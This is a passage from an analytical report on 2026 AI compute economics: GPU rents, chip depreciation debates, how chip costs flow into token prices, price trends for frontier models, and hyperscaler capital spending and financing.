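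That hasn't happened because buyers can't get enough chips. Packaging and memory are still in short supply, and a new data center needs a power connection as well as racks. While the number of chips is fixed, cost doesn't affect rent. If a cloud company has 1,000 chips and customers want 1,400 at $4 an hour, the rent rises until they want only 1,000, and it may have to rise a lot. SemiAnalysis believes that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost their users, in which case few customers would leave if the price of computing doubled. SemiAnalysis sells rental data and arranges rentals, so it profits from a busy market, but the bookings and price increases at CoreWeave and Amazon also support its view.

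Until supply catches up with demand, a cheaper node or chip design raises the profit of Nvidia or the cloud company but does little to lower rents. After that, manufacturing cost will affect rents again.

### Signs of softening in November

In the last week of November, SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX, which rents out computing from its own AI data centers, had cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. That was roughly what Anthropic and Google were paying for large clusters. Anthropic was also declining to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was already offering those chips to others from early 2027 at around $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market price at the time.

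Rents in Ornn's index had already started to fall. By November 23, the rent for the B200 was 8.8 percent below its peak of two weeks earlier, the H200 was down 16 percent and the B300 was down 24 percent from mid-October.

The case for a lasting decline is weaker than it looks from these numbers. In the week to November 28, rents rose 14.7 percent for the H200 and 4.7 percent for the B200, and only the B300 kept falling. Musk replied that groups of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper while tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has a stake in this claim because he has chips to rent out, but it fits a market in which small customers had been paying extra because chips were scarce and large customers had not. SpaceX also expects many Rubin chips in 2027 and rents out its chips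 mostly on short contracts, which gives it more reason than its rivals to fill its older machines now.

SpaceX's dependence on one customer is a bigger concern. Anthropic supplied almost a third of its revenue in the third quarter and will pay it $3.1 billion a month from December. But after early 2027 the deal can be cancelled with 90 days' notice, so it could end or its price could change soon. 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026) reports that Anthropic executives told analysts the lease would not run past the middle of 2027. Musk says Anthropic wants far more capacity. If the executives are right, a very large block of chips will come up for rent at once. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that tighter US limits on Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips abroad may free up still more.

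Even the reduced prices are far above cost. At $10 an hour, SpaceX would be charging more than twice what a Blackwell chip costs to own and run. The $5 asked for a three-year-old type of chip is about double the $2.40 that *Who Pays for Thinking?* calculates as the cost of a busy hour, before electricity, on a server of roughly that generation.

### How long does an AI chip keep its value?

The number of years a chip is assumed to last greatly affects reported profits. Depreciation on a $55,600 chip is $9,300 a year over six years and $18,500 a year over three. Alphabet and Microsoft used three years for their servers in 2020 and now use six, according to Slashdot's *The Accounting Uproar Over How Fast an AI Chip Depreciates* (2025). Meta also lengthened its estimate, which lowered its depreciation by $2.3 billion in the first nine months of 2025. That was under 4 percent of its pretax profit,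 but the effect grows as spending rises each year.

Amazon, by contrast, cut the useful life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, starting in January 2025. It cited the faster pace of technology in a filing quoted in *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (Clapham, 2025).

Critics think even a five-year depreciation period is too long. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before 2008, estimated that using realistic chip lives of two to three years would cut cloud companies' reported earnings by more than $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, according to the National Law Review. An analyst named Jarc told Fortune (2025) that chips stay economic for only a year or two now that Nvidia releases a new generation annually. Nvidia responded that customers depreciate chips over four to six years because the chips last that long.

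*The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) describes the most testable version of the argument, made by Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates. Brightman treats a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers depreciation, running costs and the cost of capital. By that standard, an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth.

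An H100 bought in early 2023 was in its fourth year in 2026. At $2.95 an hour and 70 percent use, it brought in about $18,100 that year. The cost model in *Who Pays for Thinking?* puts a year of owning and running such a chip at $14,900, including interest, plus perhaps $400 to $1,700 for electricity, which leaves a profit of roughly $1,500 to $2,800. Brightman's second-year profit of $36,000 also looks too high. One-year contracts in late 2023 paid $23,000 to $29,000 for the full year, so an owner could have made that profit only at the much higher on-demand prices. Starting from $36,000 makes the later fall in profit look steeper than it was for most owners.

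Brightman would have been nearly right in October 2025, when the one-year rate was $1.70. A year's rent about equaled the $14,900, so the cost of electricity pushed the owner into a loss. Rents have since risen enough to justify the six-year schedule, at least for now.

Even a chip that fails Brightman's test is usually worth keeping. Once bought, an H100 costs only about 50 to 65 cents an hour to run, so renting it out at $1.70 an hour still left its owner around $9,000 a year in cash. The critics are describing when a chip stops being a good investment, while the cloud companies are describing when they will switch it off. Depreciation is supposed to reflect how long a chip is used, which favors the companies, but their shareholders have more reason to care about when it stops being a good investment.

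Resale prices show how fast chips lose value without relying on rents. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) collected eBay prices for older Nvidia chips. By March 2026 an A100, released in May 2020, had lost 84 percent of its price, and a V100, released in May 2018, had lost 99.4 percent and sold for $60. Depreciating the A100 over six years would have left it with only about 3 percent of its value by then, so its market price fell more slowly than that schedule assumes. The paper also found that chips lose value faster as they age, which suggests that early losses are smaller than critics assume. However, these prices are for single used cards, and a cloud company trying to sell 50,000 at once would get less for each.

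Nearly everyone who argues that chips have long useful lives benefits from that claim. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders that chips last five to six years, an estimate that raises Amazon's reported profits. Nvidia, which sells the chips, told investors in November that customers were renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips at twice the original price, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026). For the H100, that is believable for contracts signed in 2025 but hard to reconcile with those signed at around $3 an hour in 2023. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that older chips stay useful because they can run freely downloadable models cheaply, and Ornn sells data to people who trade on such forecasts. Tunguz is a venture investor, and Silicon Data's investors include Bank of America and Citi.

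The 2026 rents don't settle the dispute, because they reflect a shortage. Once Rubin chips are plentiful, Blackwell will have to compete with them on cost per token. If Rubin is 1.5 times better on that measure, as Ibarra and colleagues estimated at moderate speeds, a Blackwell chip that costs $3.21 an hour would have to rent for about $2.14 to match. At 70 percent use, that rent would leave about $9,100 a year after running and building costs, almost exactly enough to cover six-year depreciation but not interest. After another generation with the same gain, the chip would leave about $4,700 a year, or half of that depreciation.

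An owner who rented out Blackwell chips at 2026 prices has already earned back the purchase price and can afford a fall in rents. A buyer who pays $108,000 for a Rubin chip in 2027 can't count on recovering the price that quickly, and needs rents of almost $6 an hour for five years, during which at least two newer generations will arrive.

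## How do chip costs reach the price of using a frontier model?

A rise in chip manufacturing costs has very little effect on the price of using a frontier model. If wafer prices rose by half and every company after TSMC in the supply chain kept its percentage margin, a token would cost about 3 percent more to produce. Chip rents, the size of the model and the speed of its replies matter much more. In 2026 the price American firms paid per token kept falling, even though rents for Blackwell chips roughly tripled and OpenAI and Anthropic were selling new top models at higher list prices.

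### From an hour to a million tokens

The cost of running a model on a rented chip is a simple division:

cost per million tokens = price of a GPU-hour ÷ millions of tokens produced in that hour

In the second half of 2023, an H100 rented for $6.62 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis's composite index. If the chip produced 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour, each million would cost $1.84 in rent. At a fifth of that speed, each million would cost about $9.20. The rate of 1,000 tokens a second is a round-number assumption, because AI developers rarely disclose how many tokens each chip produces. The H100's memory speed helps explain how a chip could reach that rate.

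To write one token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. The H100 reads 3.4 terabytes a second, so it can read 34 gigabytes of weights 100 times a second. A single user would get at most 100 tokens a second and would have to pay the chip's whole rent. With batching, the chip uses each read of the weights to write the next token in many conversations. Ten users could then share the rent and get up to 1,000 tokens a second in total.

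| H100 at $6.62 an hour | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 34 GB of weights, 1 user | 100 | $18.40 |
| 34 GB of weights, 2 users | 200 | $9.20 |
| 34 GB of weights, 10 users | 1,000 | $1.84 |
| 68 GB of weights, 10 users | 500 | $3.68 |

The table is a best case because it accounts only for reading the weights. The chip also stores data about each conversation in memory and has to read it for every token, so long conversations slow it down. With enough users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and a bigger batch stops helping, but users notice slower replies well before that.

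Developers let customers choose between speed and price. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, and a 50 percent discount for requests that can wait to be processed in bulk. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a wider range of prices. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra, its top model, cost $20 in bulk, $40 at the standard speed, $80 in fast mode and $120 in a mode called Ultrafast, whose price will rise to $240 in March 2027. The model is the same in every case, so customers who pay more are buying a larger share of a chip's time.

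Reading a prompt costs less than writing an answer, since the chip can process all of a prompt's tokens together. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all cost five times as much per output token as per input token.

Caching saves even more. When a user sends a second message, the model has to process the whole conversation again unless the developer has stored the results of the first pass. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens for fresh input to Claude Fable 5.2, its top generally available model, and $0.20 per million for input it has already stored. Storing the input for five minutes costs $10 per million. Suppose a coding agent sends the same 100,000 tokens of background 50 times, never more than a few minutes apart. Without caching, that input would cost $40. With caching, the first pass would cost $1 and the other 49 would cost $0.98 in total.

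### What a more expensive wafer adds to a token

If TSMC raised the price of Blackwell's wafers by 50 percent, the two logic dies in a B200 would cost Nvidia about $440 more. The table shows how that increase would affect the price per token, first if companies pass on only their extra cost and then if they keep their percentage margin.

| Stage | Starting value | Each company adds only its extra cost | Each company keeps its percentage margin |
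|---|---|---|---|
| Two logic dies | $870 | +$440 (50%) | +$440 (50%) |
| AI chip | $32,000 | +$440 (1.4%) | +$2,200 (7%) |
| Cost of a busy hour | $3.21 | +2 cents (0.6%) | +9 cents (3%) |
| Cost of a million tokens | $0.89 | +0.5 cents (0.6%) | +2.6 cents (3%) |

The $3.21 is the cost of owning a GB300, which has as many dies as the B200. The extra cost is spread over the same five years at the same interest rate and 70 percent use. The last row again assumes 1,000 tokens a second.

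If the cloud company and the AI developer also keep their percentage margins, the price of a million output tokens would rise from $40 to about $41.20. Counting the dies lost in failed packages would add roughly another 30 cents. The real increase would probably be smaller, because the developer's price also covers researchers and training runs, whose costs don't rise in proportion to the cost of the chips that serve customers.

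The effect on price could even be zero for a while. When chips are as scarce as they were in late 2026, the rent doesn't depend on their cost, so an extra 9 cents an hour in costs would come out of the owner's profit. The table also assumes the chip stays the same, but moving to a newer node would probably make each token slightly cheaper.

Memory prices and rents have far larger effects. If the B200's memory cost $32 per gigabyte instead of $15, and Nvidia kept its percentage margin, a busy hour would cost about 69 cents, or 21 percent, more. Blackwell rents rose from $2.75 an hour in February 2026 to about $9.07 in November, which raised the cost of a million tokens from $0.76 to $2.52 for anyone who rented at those prices.

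### How fast the price of a given score falls

A token from a 2026 model does more than a token from a 2023 model, so the price of a token is a poor guide to the price of completing a task. One solution is to choose a level of ability, measured by a score on a standard test, and track the cheapest way to reach it.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT (2025) did this for three tests. GPQA Diamond asks PhD-level science questions, AIME is a mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix faults in real software. The researchers took each model's score and the number of tokens it used from Epoch AI. They took the cheapest provider's token prices from the Internet Archive's copies of the website Artificial Analysis, saved between April 2024 and November 2025. They then multiplied tokens by price to get the cost of running the whole test. They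 counted each change in a model's price as a new data point, which gave 138 points from 93 models for GPQA but only 21 points from 19 models for SWE-bench Verified.

They then fitted this equation to each test:

log(cost of the test) = a + b × score + c × time

The score enters as the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, so a rise from 90 to 95 percent counts for more than a rise from 50 to 55. The coefficient b measures how much more a better score costs at a given time. The main coefficient of interest, c, gives the yearly change in cost for models with the same score.

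The main results use only models on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no earlier model was both cheaper and better. The table gives the factor by which the cost fell each year.

| Test | All models on the frontier | 90% interval | Open-weight models on the frontier | Open-weight, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| AIME | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
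| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7–32 | too few models | too few models |

This is the basis for the paper's headline figure of a 5- to 10-fold fall in price each year. The interval for SWE-bench Verified includes values below 1, which would mean that prices rose, so this benchmark adds little evidence.

The last two columns are meant to isolate the effect of better algorithms, which here means everything except hardware and profit margins. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the computing. Gundlach and colleagues therefore used open-weight models to remove the effect of shrinking profits, then allowed for hardware getting 30 percent cheaper each year. That left an improvement of about 3 times a year.

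The 30 percent figure comes from chips' purchase prices, but it also fits rental prices. SemiAnalysis' H100 rental index fell by about 31 percent a year between the second quarter of 2024 and October 2025. For a company that has to rent chips at the new prices, a tripling of rents, like Blackwell's in 2026, would cancel about a year of algorithmic progress at a rate of about threefold a year.

The weakest part of the estimate is the choice of models, because it leaves out every model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, and so counts mainly the successes. With all open-weight models included, the cost of a given GPQA score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, which leaves no gain from algorithms after the hardware adjustment. On AIME, the gain left for algorithms is a factor of 1.9 a year. Gundlach and colleagues reply that buyers pick the cheapest model that is good enough,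 and that many of the other models are built for something else, such as quick replies. That is a good reason to use the higher figure, a factor of 3 a year, for what a careful buyer pays, but it probably overstates technical progress across the whole field.

They also cite a study that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025 with hardware held constant, but that is less than 2-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) offers better evidence that the figure is about right. It finds the figure close to the yearly improvement in the efficiency of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a model.

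### Why earlier estimates were higher

Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score on a test fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and answered 33 percent of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model cost $0.12 and scored 53 percent. Epoch AI's trend line shows the price of matching GPT-4's score falling by a factor of 40 a year.

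Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figures. First, they priced a whole test instead of a single token, and newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. A model that costs a tenth as much per token but uses five times as many tokens still costs half as much per test. Second, their data starts in April 2024, after the first rush of price cuts. Third, it includes nearly ten times as many models for each test.

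Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, for example by training a small model to imitate a large one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more computing in training can cut the computing needed to run a model to about a tenth. Part of the fall in token prices therefore came from shifting costs from running models to training them. A developer has to serve a lot of tokens before the savings cover the extra training.

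In both studies, the price of achieving the best scores fell fastest. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 31 per year for models in the highest range of GPQA scores, compared with 1.7 in the lowest range. Waiting a year therefore saves far more for someone who wants the newest model's abilities than for someone who wants a simple chatbot.

### Why the best model costs more to run

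The cost of reaching a given score fell, but the cost of setting a new record rose. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on each of their three tests cost 3 to 18 times more every year. The rate is very uncertain because it rests on only five to seven record-setting models per test, but the upward direction is clear enough from the cost of individual runs. OpenAI's o3 model used about $3,000 of computing per task in its most expensive run on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and some models cost thousands of dollars to run through SWE-bench Verified once.

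This is because developers spend the savings on more capable models. In an example from the paper, the price of computing falls to a tenth, but raising the score by one more point takes 100 times as much computing, so the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. Larger models need more computing per token, and models that reason at length need more tokens. For the same reasons, the cost of running a test stayed flat or rose across all the models in the data, not just the record-setters.

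How much of the progress came from spending more depends on the test. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held constant. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, record scores improved just 12 to 14 percent faster than scores adjusted for cost. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that scores on these two tests gained more from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from its results. Reinforcement learning makes training more expensive without directly raising the cost of an answer.

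If each generation of models needs several times more computing per task, a 1.5-fold gain in performance per dollar from a new chip doesn't make the newest model cheaper to use, but lets developers offer a more demanding model at a price some customers will accept.

### List prices since GPT-4

OpenAI's first GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens in March 2023. Epoch AI's $37.50 is the average price per million tokens for a customer who sends three tokens for every one received, and the last column below uses the same mix. The November and December 2026 prices come from OpenAI, from Anthropic, and from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The GPT-4 Turbo price comes from *Prices Tumble*, the GPT-5 price from UsagePricing (2026), and the GPT-5.2 price from TestingCatalog.

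| Model | Date | Input | Output | Average at three to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $10 | $30 | $15.00 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 | $7.50 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 | $10 | $3.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 | $14 | $4.81 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $16.00 |
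| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | $15 | $75 | $30.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10 | $50 | $20.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $16.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | December 2026 | $4 | $20 | $8.00 |

OpenAI's main model became about ten times cheaper between 2023 and 2025, but its top model then became nearly six times more expensive in about a year. Most of that increase comes from a change in which model counts as the top one. In December 2025 OpenAI also sold GPT-5.2 Pro, at $21 per million input tokens and $168 per million output tokens, according to TestingCatalog. OpenAI's rates for business users of ChatGPT list Astra, its top model, as "GPT-6 Pro" and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol as "GPT-6". Going by those names, the Pro model's average price fell from about $58 to $20, and the ordinary model's fell from $4.81 to $4.

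Anthropic's prices follow the same pattern. Its Opus models went from $15 and $75 to $5 and $25, and Opus 5.5 now costs $4 and $20. The company added Fable above Opus, at twice the price Opus had at the time. Fable 5 launched at less than half the price of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. So developers cut the price of each existing tier and added a more expensive one above it.

Google's increase is partly due to the end of a temporary offer. Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon cost $2 and $10 until the end of November 2026 because Google was giving half of the money back as credits, and the price doubled to $4 and $20 when the offer ended. The new price is still well above the $2 and $12 that Google charges for Gemini 3.1 Pro with prompts of ordinary length.

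The top prices soon fell. Fable 5.1 came out in September at $10 and $50, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces a 20 percent cut for Fable 5.1's successor. In its results table, Opus 5.5 scores 45.5 percent on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, against 32.4 percent for Fable 5.1, at 40 percent of Fable 5.1's price per token. The table doesn't include the number of tokens each model used, so the saving per task could be larger or smaller than the saving per token.

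List prices also don't reflect some of the biggest cuts. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it kept the base price the same but cut the price of reusing stored input, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. That price fell from $1 per million stored tokens to $0.25, which lowered the input bill from $6.15 to about $2.50 for the coding agent that sends 100,000 tokens 50 times.

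### What firms actually paid

Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, can see what its American customers pay for AI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price per million tokens fell 41 percent, from $1.15 in March 2026, the highest of the year, to $0.68 in early September. An earlier Ramp analysis, *The cost of AI is decreasing* (2025), reports a drop from $10 to $2.50 in the year to March 2025, although Ramp may have counted tokens differently then.

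Caching probably explains most of the gap between the $0.68 average and list prices of $8 and $40, because agents repeatedly send the same background. With a hypothetical mix of 95 percent stored input, 4 percent new input that Anthropic stores for five minutes, and 1 percent output, a firm that used only Fable 5.2 would pay about $1 per million tokens.

Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the fall to developers cutting prices, including an 80 percent cut to OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna model, and to customers moving to cheaper models. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports Kharazian's finding that companies are setting defaults that steer employees away from frontier models. The frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53 percent in early August to 45 percent in September.

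The first cause seems to have mattered more, at least in August. Frontier models took 67.7 percent of spending in September with about 45 percent of the tokens, so their tokens cost around 2.6 times as much as other models' tokens. At that ratio, a drop in their share of tokens from 53 to 45 percent would lower the average price by only about 7 percent. Over roughly the same weeks, the average price that Ramp's customers paid fell 38 percent for OpenAI's models, to 48 cents, and 22 percent for Anthropic's, to 90 cents. Price cuts, more caching and moves between models within the same tier must account for the rest of the decline.

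Other data also suggests that most of the fall came after the spring. YipitData, which tracks developers' use of models as well as larger companies' use through cloud services, found that prices declined only 6 percent from January to the end of May, so the biggest buyers may also have saved less than Ramp's customers did. The decline then sped up, with Kharazian (2026) reporting a further fall of 21 percent in a month in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that, in a different set of data, the average price fell 39 percent from October to November, while the number of tokens sold rose 79 percent and spending rose only 8 percent.

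Token prices therefore fell fastest in the same months when chip rents were at or near their peak. This can happen because the output of top models has sold for far more than the computing behind it costs. At $10.85 an hour, the late November rent for a B300, a chip has to generate only 75 tokens a second to cover its rent if a million tokens sell for $40. Many developers also own their chips or signed long contracts before rents rose, so they weren't paying November's rents. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been competing for customers. Kharazian thinks Anthropic has some pricing power, since it charged nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI all year, but that this advantage is shrinking. xAI's rapid gains among Ramp's customers in October increased the competitive pressure on both.

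The margin over chip rent is much smaller for cheap models. GPT-6 Luna's output costs $0.50 per million tokens, according to Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud company. At that price, a chip rented for $10.85 an hour would have to generate about 6,000 tokens a second to cover its rent. A small model can do that with large batches, but a developer with a small margin may have to raise prices if it renews its chip contracts at 2026 rents.

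### Who can afford the top tier

An hour of ordinary work with a top model is cheap. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session with Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs $0.58, including a small session fee. The same session with Fable 5.2 would cost $1.08.

The bill grows when many agents work at once. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are copies of a model that each take on part of a task. If a thousand of them each used as much as that one-hour session, the job would cost about $1,080. This kind of use accounts for far more of the difference in spending between firms than the price per token does. In October 2026 the top 1 percent of Ramp's customers spent a median of $10,200 a month per employee on AI, the top 10 percent spent $801, and the median firm spent $16.32. At list prices, the median firm's spending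 would buy about 15 of those one-hour Fable 5.2 sessions per employee each month, and the top 1 percent's median would buy more than 9,000.

Individuals mostly use these models through subscriptions, which charge a flat fee and limit usage. The limit protects the developer, because each extra token uses computing time but brings in no extra money. Yotta Labs reports that OpenAI includes GPT-6.2 Astra in ChatGPT's Pro plans, at $100 and $200 a month, with a cap on messages. At the list price, $200 would buy 5 million of Astra's output tokens, so the $200 plan saves money only for subscribers who use more than that, while those who use less pay extra for the simplicity of a flat fee.

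AI companies have been moving the heaviest use from flat fees to usage-based billing. From June 23, 2026, subscribers who used Fable 5 paid for it with credits at the same rates as software developers, according to Apidog, which makes programming tools. Fable 5.2 is available on Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans. OpenAI now bills ChatGPT Enterprise customers by the token, and Astra costs five times as much as Sol. Companies billed by usage have a clear reason to make a cheaper model the default, and Kharazian says many are doing so.

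Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the cost of running the best models keeps rising, access could narrow to users with large budgets, whereas many consumers can use the best models today. Ramp's figures partly support this concern, since 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms. But the figures may also reflect how useful AI currently is in different jobs. Engineering teams account for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, so a restaurant chain that spends $16 per employee may have little use for coding agents.

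The price of a given benchmark score falls over time, so a smaller budget is a handicap only for a while. A firm that couldn't afford Fable 5.1 in September could get better results on some coding work from Opus 5.5 within a few months, for less than half the price per token. The delay matters most where being first is valuable, such as in finance, security or AI research. Some of the strongest models are restricted for reasons other than price. Mythos 5 had the same price as Fable 5, but Anthropic limits its Mythos models to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

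## Who pays for all this computing, and does the spending earn a return?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta buy much of the world's new AI computing. Until recently they could pay for it from the profits of their older businesses. In the third quarter of 2026, three of the four spent more cash than they took in, so lenders and shareholders now pay for more of it. The spending can earn a return if AI revenue keeps growing at roughly its 2026 pace for several more years, but probably not if revenue stays where it is.

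### What the biggest buyers spend

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the four companies' plans for 2026 capital expenditure after their October results.

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
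| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Amazon's figure includes robots and satellites and compares with $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, so the cut doesn't point to weaker demand. TSMC's budget for all of 2026 is about what these four companies spend in an average month.

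FactSet (2026) expected the five big cloud companies, including Oracle, to spend a total of more than $690 billion in fiscal 2026. That is less than Fitzgerald's total for the other four companies, probably because Microsoft's and Oracle's fiscal years ended by June, before the latest increases.

Roughly a third of the four companies' spending probably goes on AI chips, or around $240 billion in 2026. Alphabet put about 65 percent of its third-quarter infrastructure spending into servers and networking, and the rest into data centers. At Morgan Stanley's prices of $55,000 per Rubin chip and $7.8 million per rack, the chips make up half the cost of a rack, and half of 65 percent is about a third. The true share could be much lower, because some servers contain no AI chips, and Alphabet and Amazon pay much less for chips of their own design.

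OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest probably ran smaller companies' models and the systems that choose which ads and posts people see, so advertisers already pay for a good part of the hardware through Google and Meta.

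### Who supplies the missing cash

Epoch AI compared the five companies' capital expenditure with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. Spending was growing about 70 percent a year and cash flow about 23 percent, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, The Decoder reported.

The forecast was close. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow that quarter. The combined free cash flow of the four largest spenders over twelve months fell to $62 billion from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion. Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall in the quarter also reflected a European fine and parts it bought for the TPU systems it sells. Oracle is in the weakest position because it lacks the others' large cash reserves. Its free cash flow had reached about minus $24 billion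 by June, according to South (2026) in *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft*.

Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and others have issued bonds. In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, equal to about two fifths of the four biggest spenders' capital expenditure. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and financing of this kind makes trouble at one company more likely to spread to others.

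"Circular" refers to companies that are each other's suppliers, customers and investors. Google and Amazon, for example, own stakes in Anthropic and rent computing to it. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud alone. If Anthropic's growth stalled, Google could lose a very large customer and part of the value of its investment.

Morgan Stanley has warned about a similar sum owed by riskier borrowers. It considers up to $300 billion of bonds vulnerable if token prices fall, Roytburg reports. Neoclouds issued these bonds to build data centers before they had signed tenants. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion for a one-gigawatt data center, $300 billion would build about eight gigawatts, four times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Neoclouds can repay their lenders only from rent, while Amazon can draw on its shops and ordinary cloud business.

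In late 2026 those rents were two to three times the cost of owning a Blackwell chip, so neoclouds with working data centers could repay their debts. Neoclouds whose data centers open after rents have fallen face more risk. Hutcheson (2026) examined Anthropic's expansion in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* and concluded that a lack of money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. That is compatible with the Bank's warning, since lenders can supply plenty of money and still lose some of it.

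### What it costs to train a model

Developers of frontier models used to need a much more expensive training run for each new generation. The 2024 paper *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimated that the cost of the largest runs was growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, and projected that such runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Anthropic's recent models don't seem to follow that trend. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. He added that outside estimates had typically been too high. His figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a clarification relayed in backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

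An H100 does up to 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If training uses 40 percent of that speed, which is an assumption, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, the run costs about $210 million.

Kaplan said "most," so there may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Nesov also cut an earlier estimate of the computing used for the Opus 4 models from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Kaplan's numbers cover only Anthropic, and other developers may train differently.

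Total spending still kept rising. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. A $210 million training run would be about 2 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter spending, and five would be about a tenth.

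Much of the remainder goes on experiments. Before a long run, developers test many training methods on a smaller scale to avoid spending months of computing on a flawed one. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, described these tests as essential in an interview quoted by Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A better method gives a more capable model for the same number of operations, so research computing can partly replace a bigger run. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability. Consistent with this, evaluators didn't find xAI's Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals, although it was pretrained on more data than any earlier model.

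Serving customers takes the other large share. Anthropic trains a model once, but it needs more chips for every new customer who uses the model. A developer has to pay for a training run before it knows whether anyone will buy the model, but most of the computing that serves customers brings in money as it runs, unless the developer has committed to more chips than it can use.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

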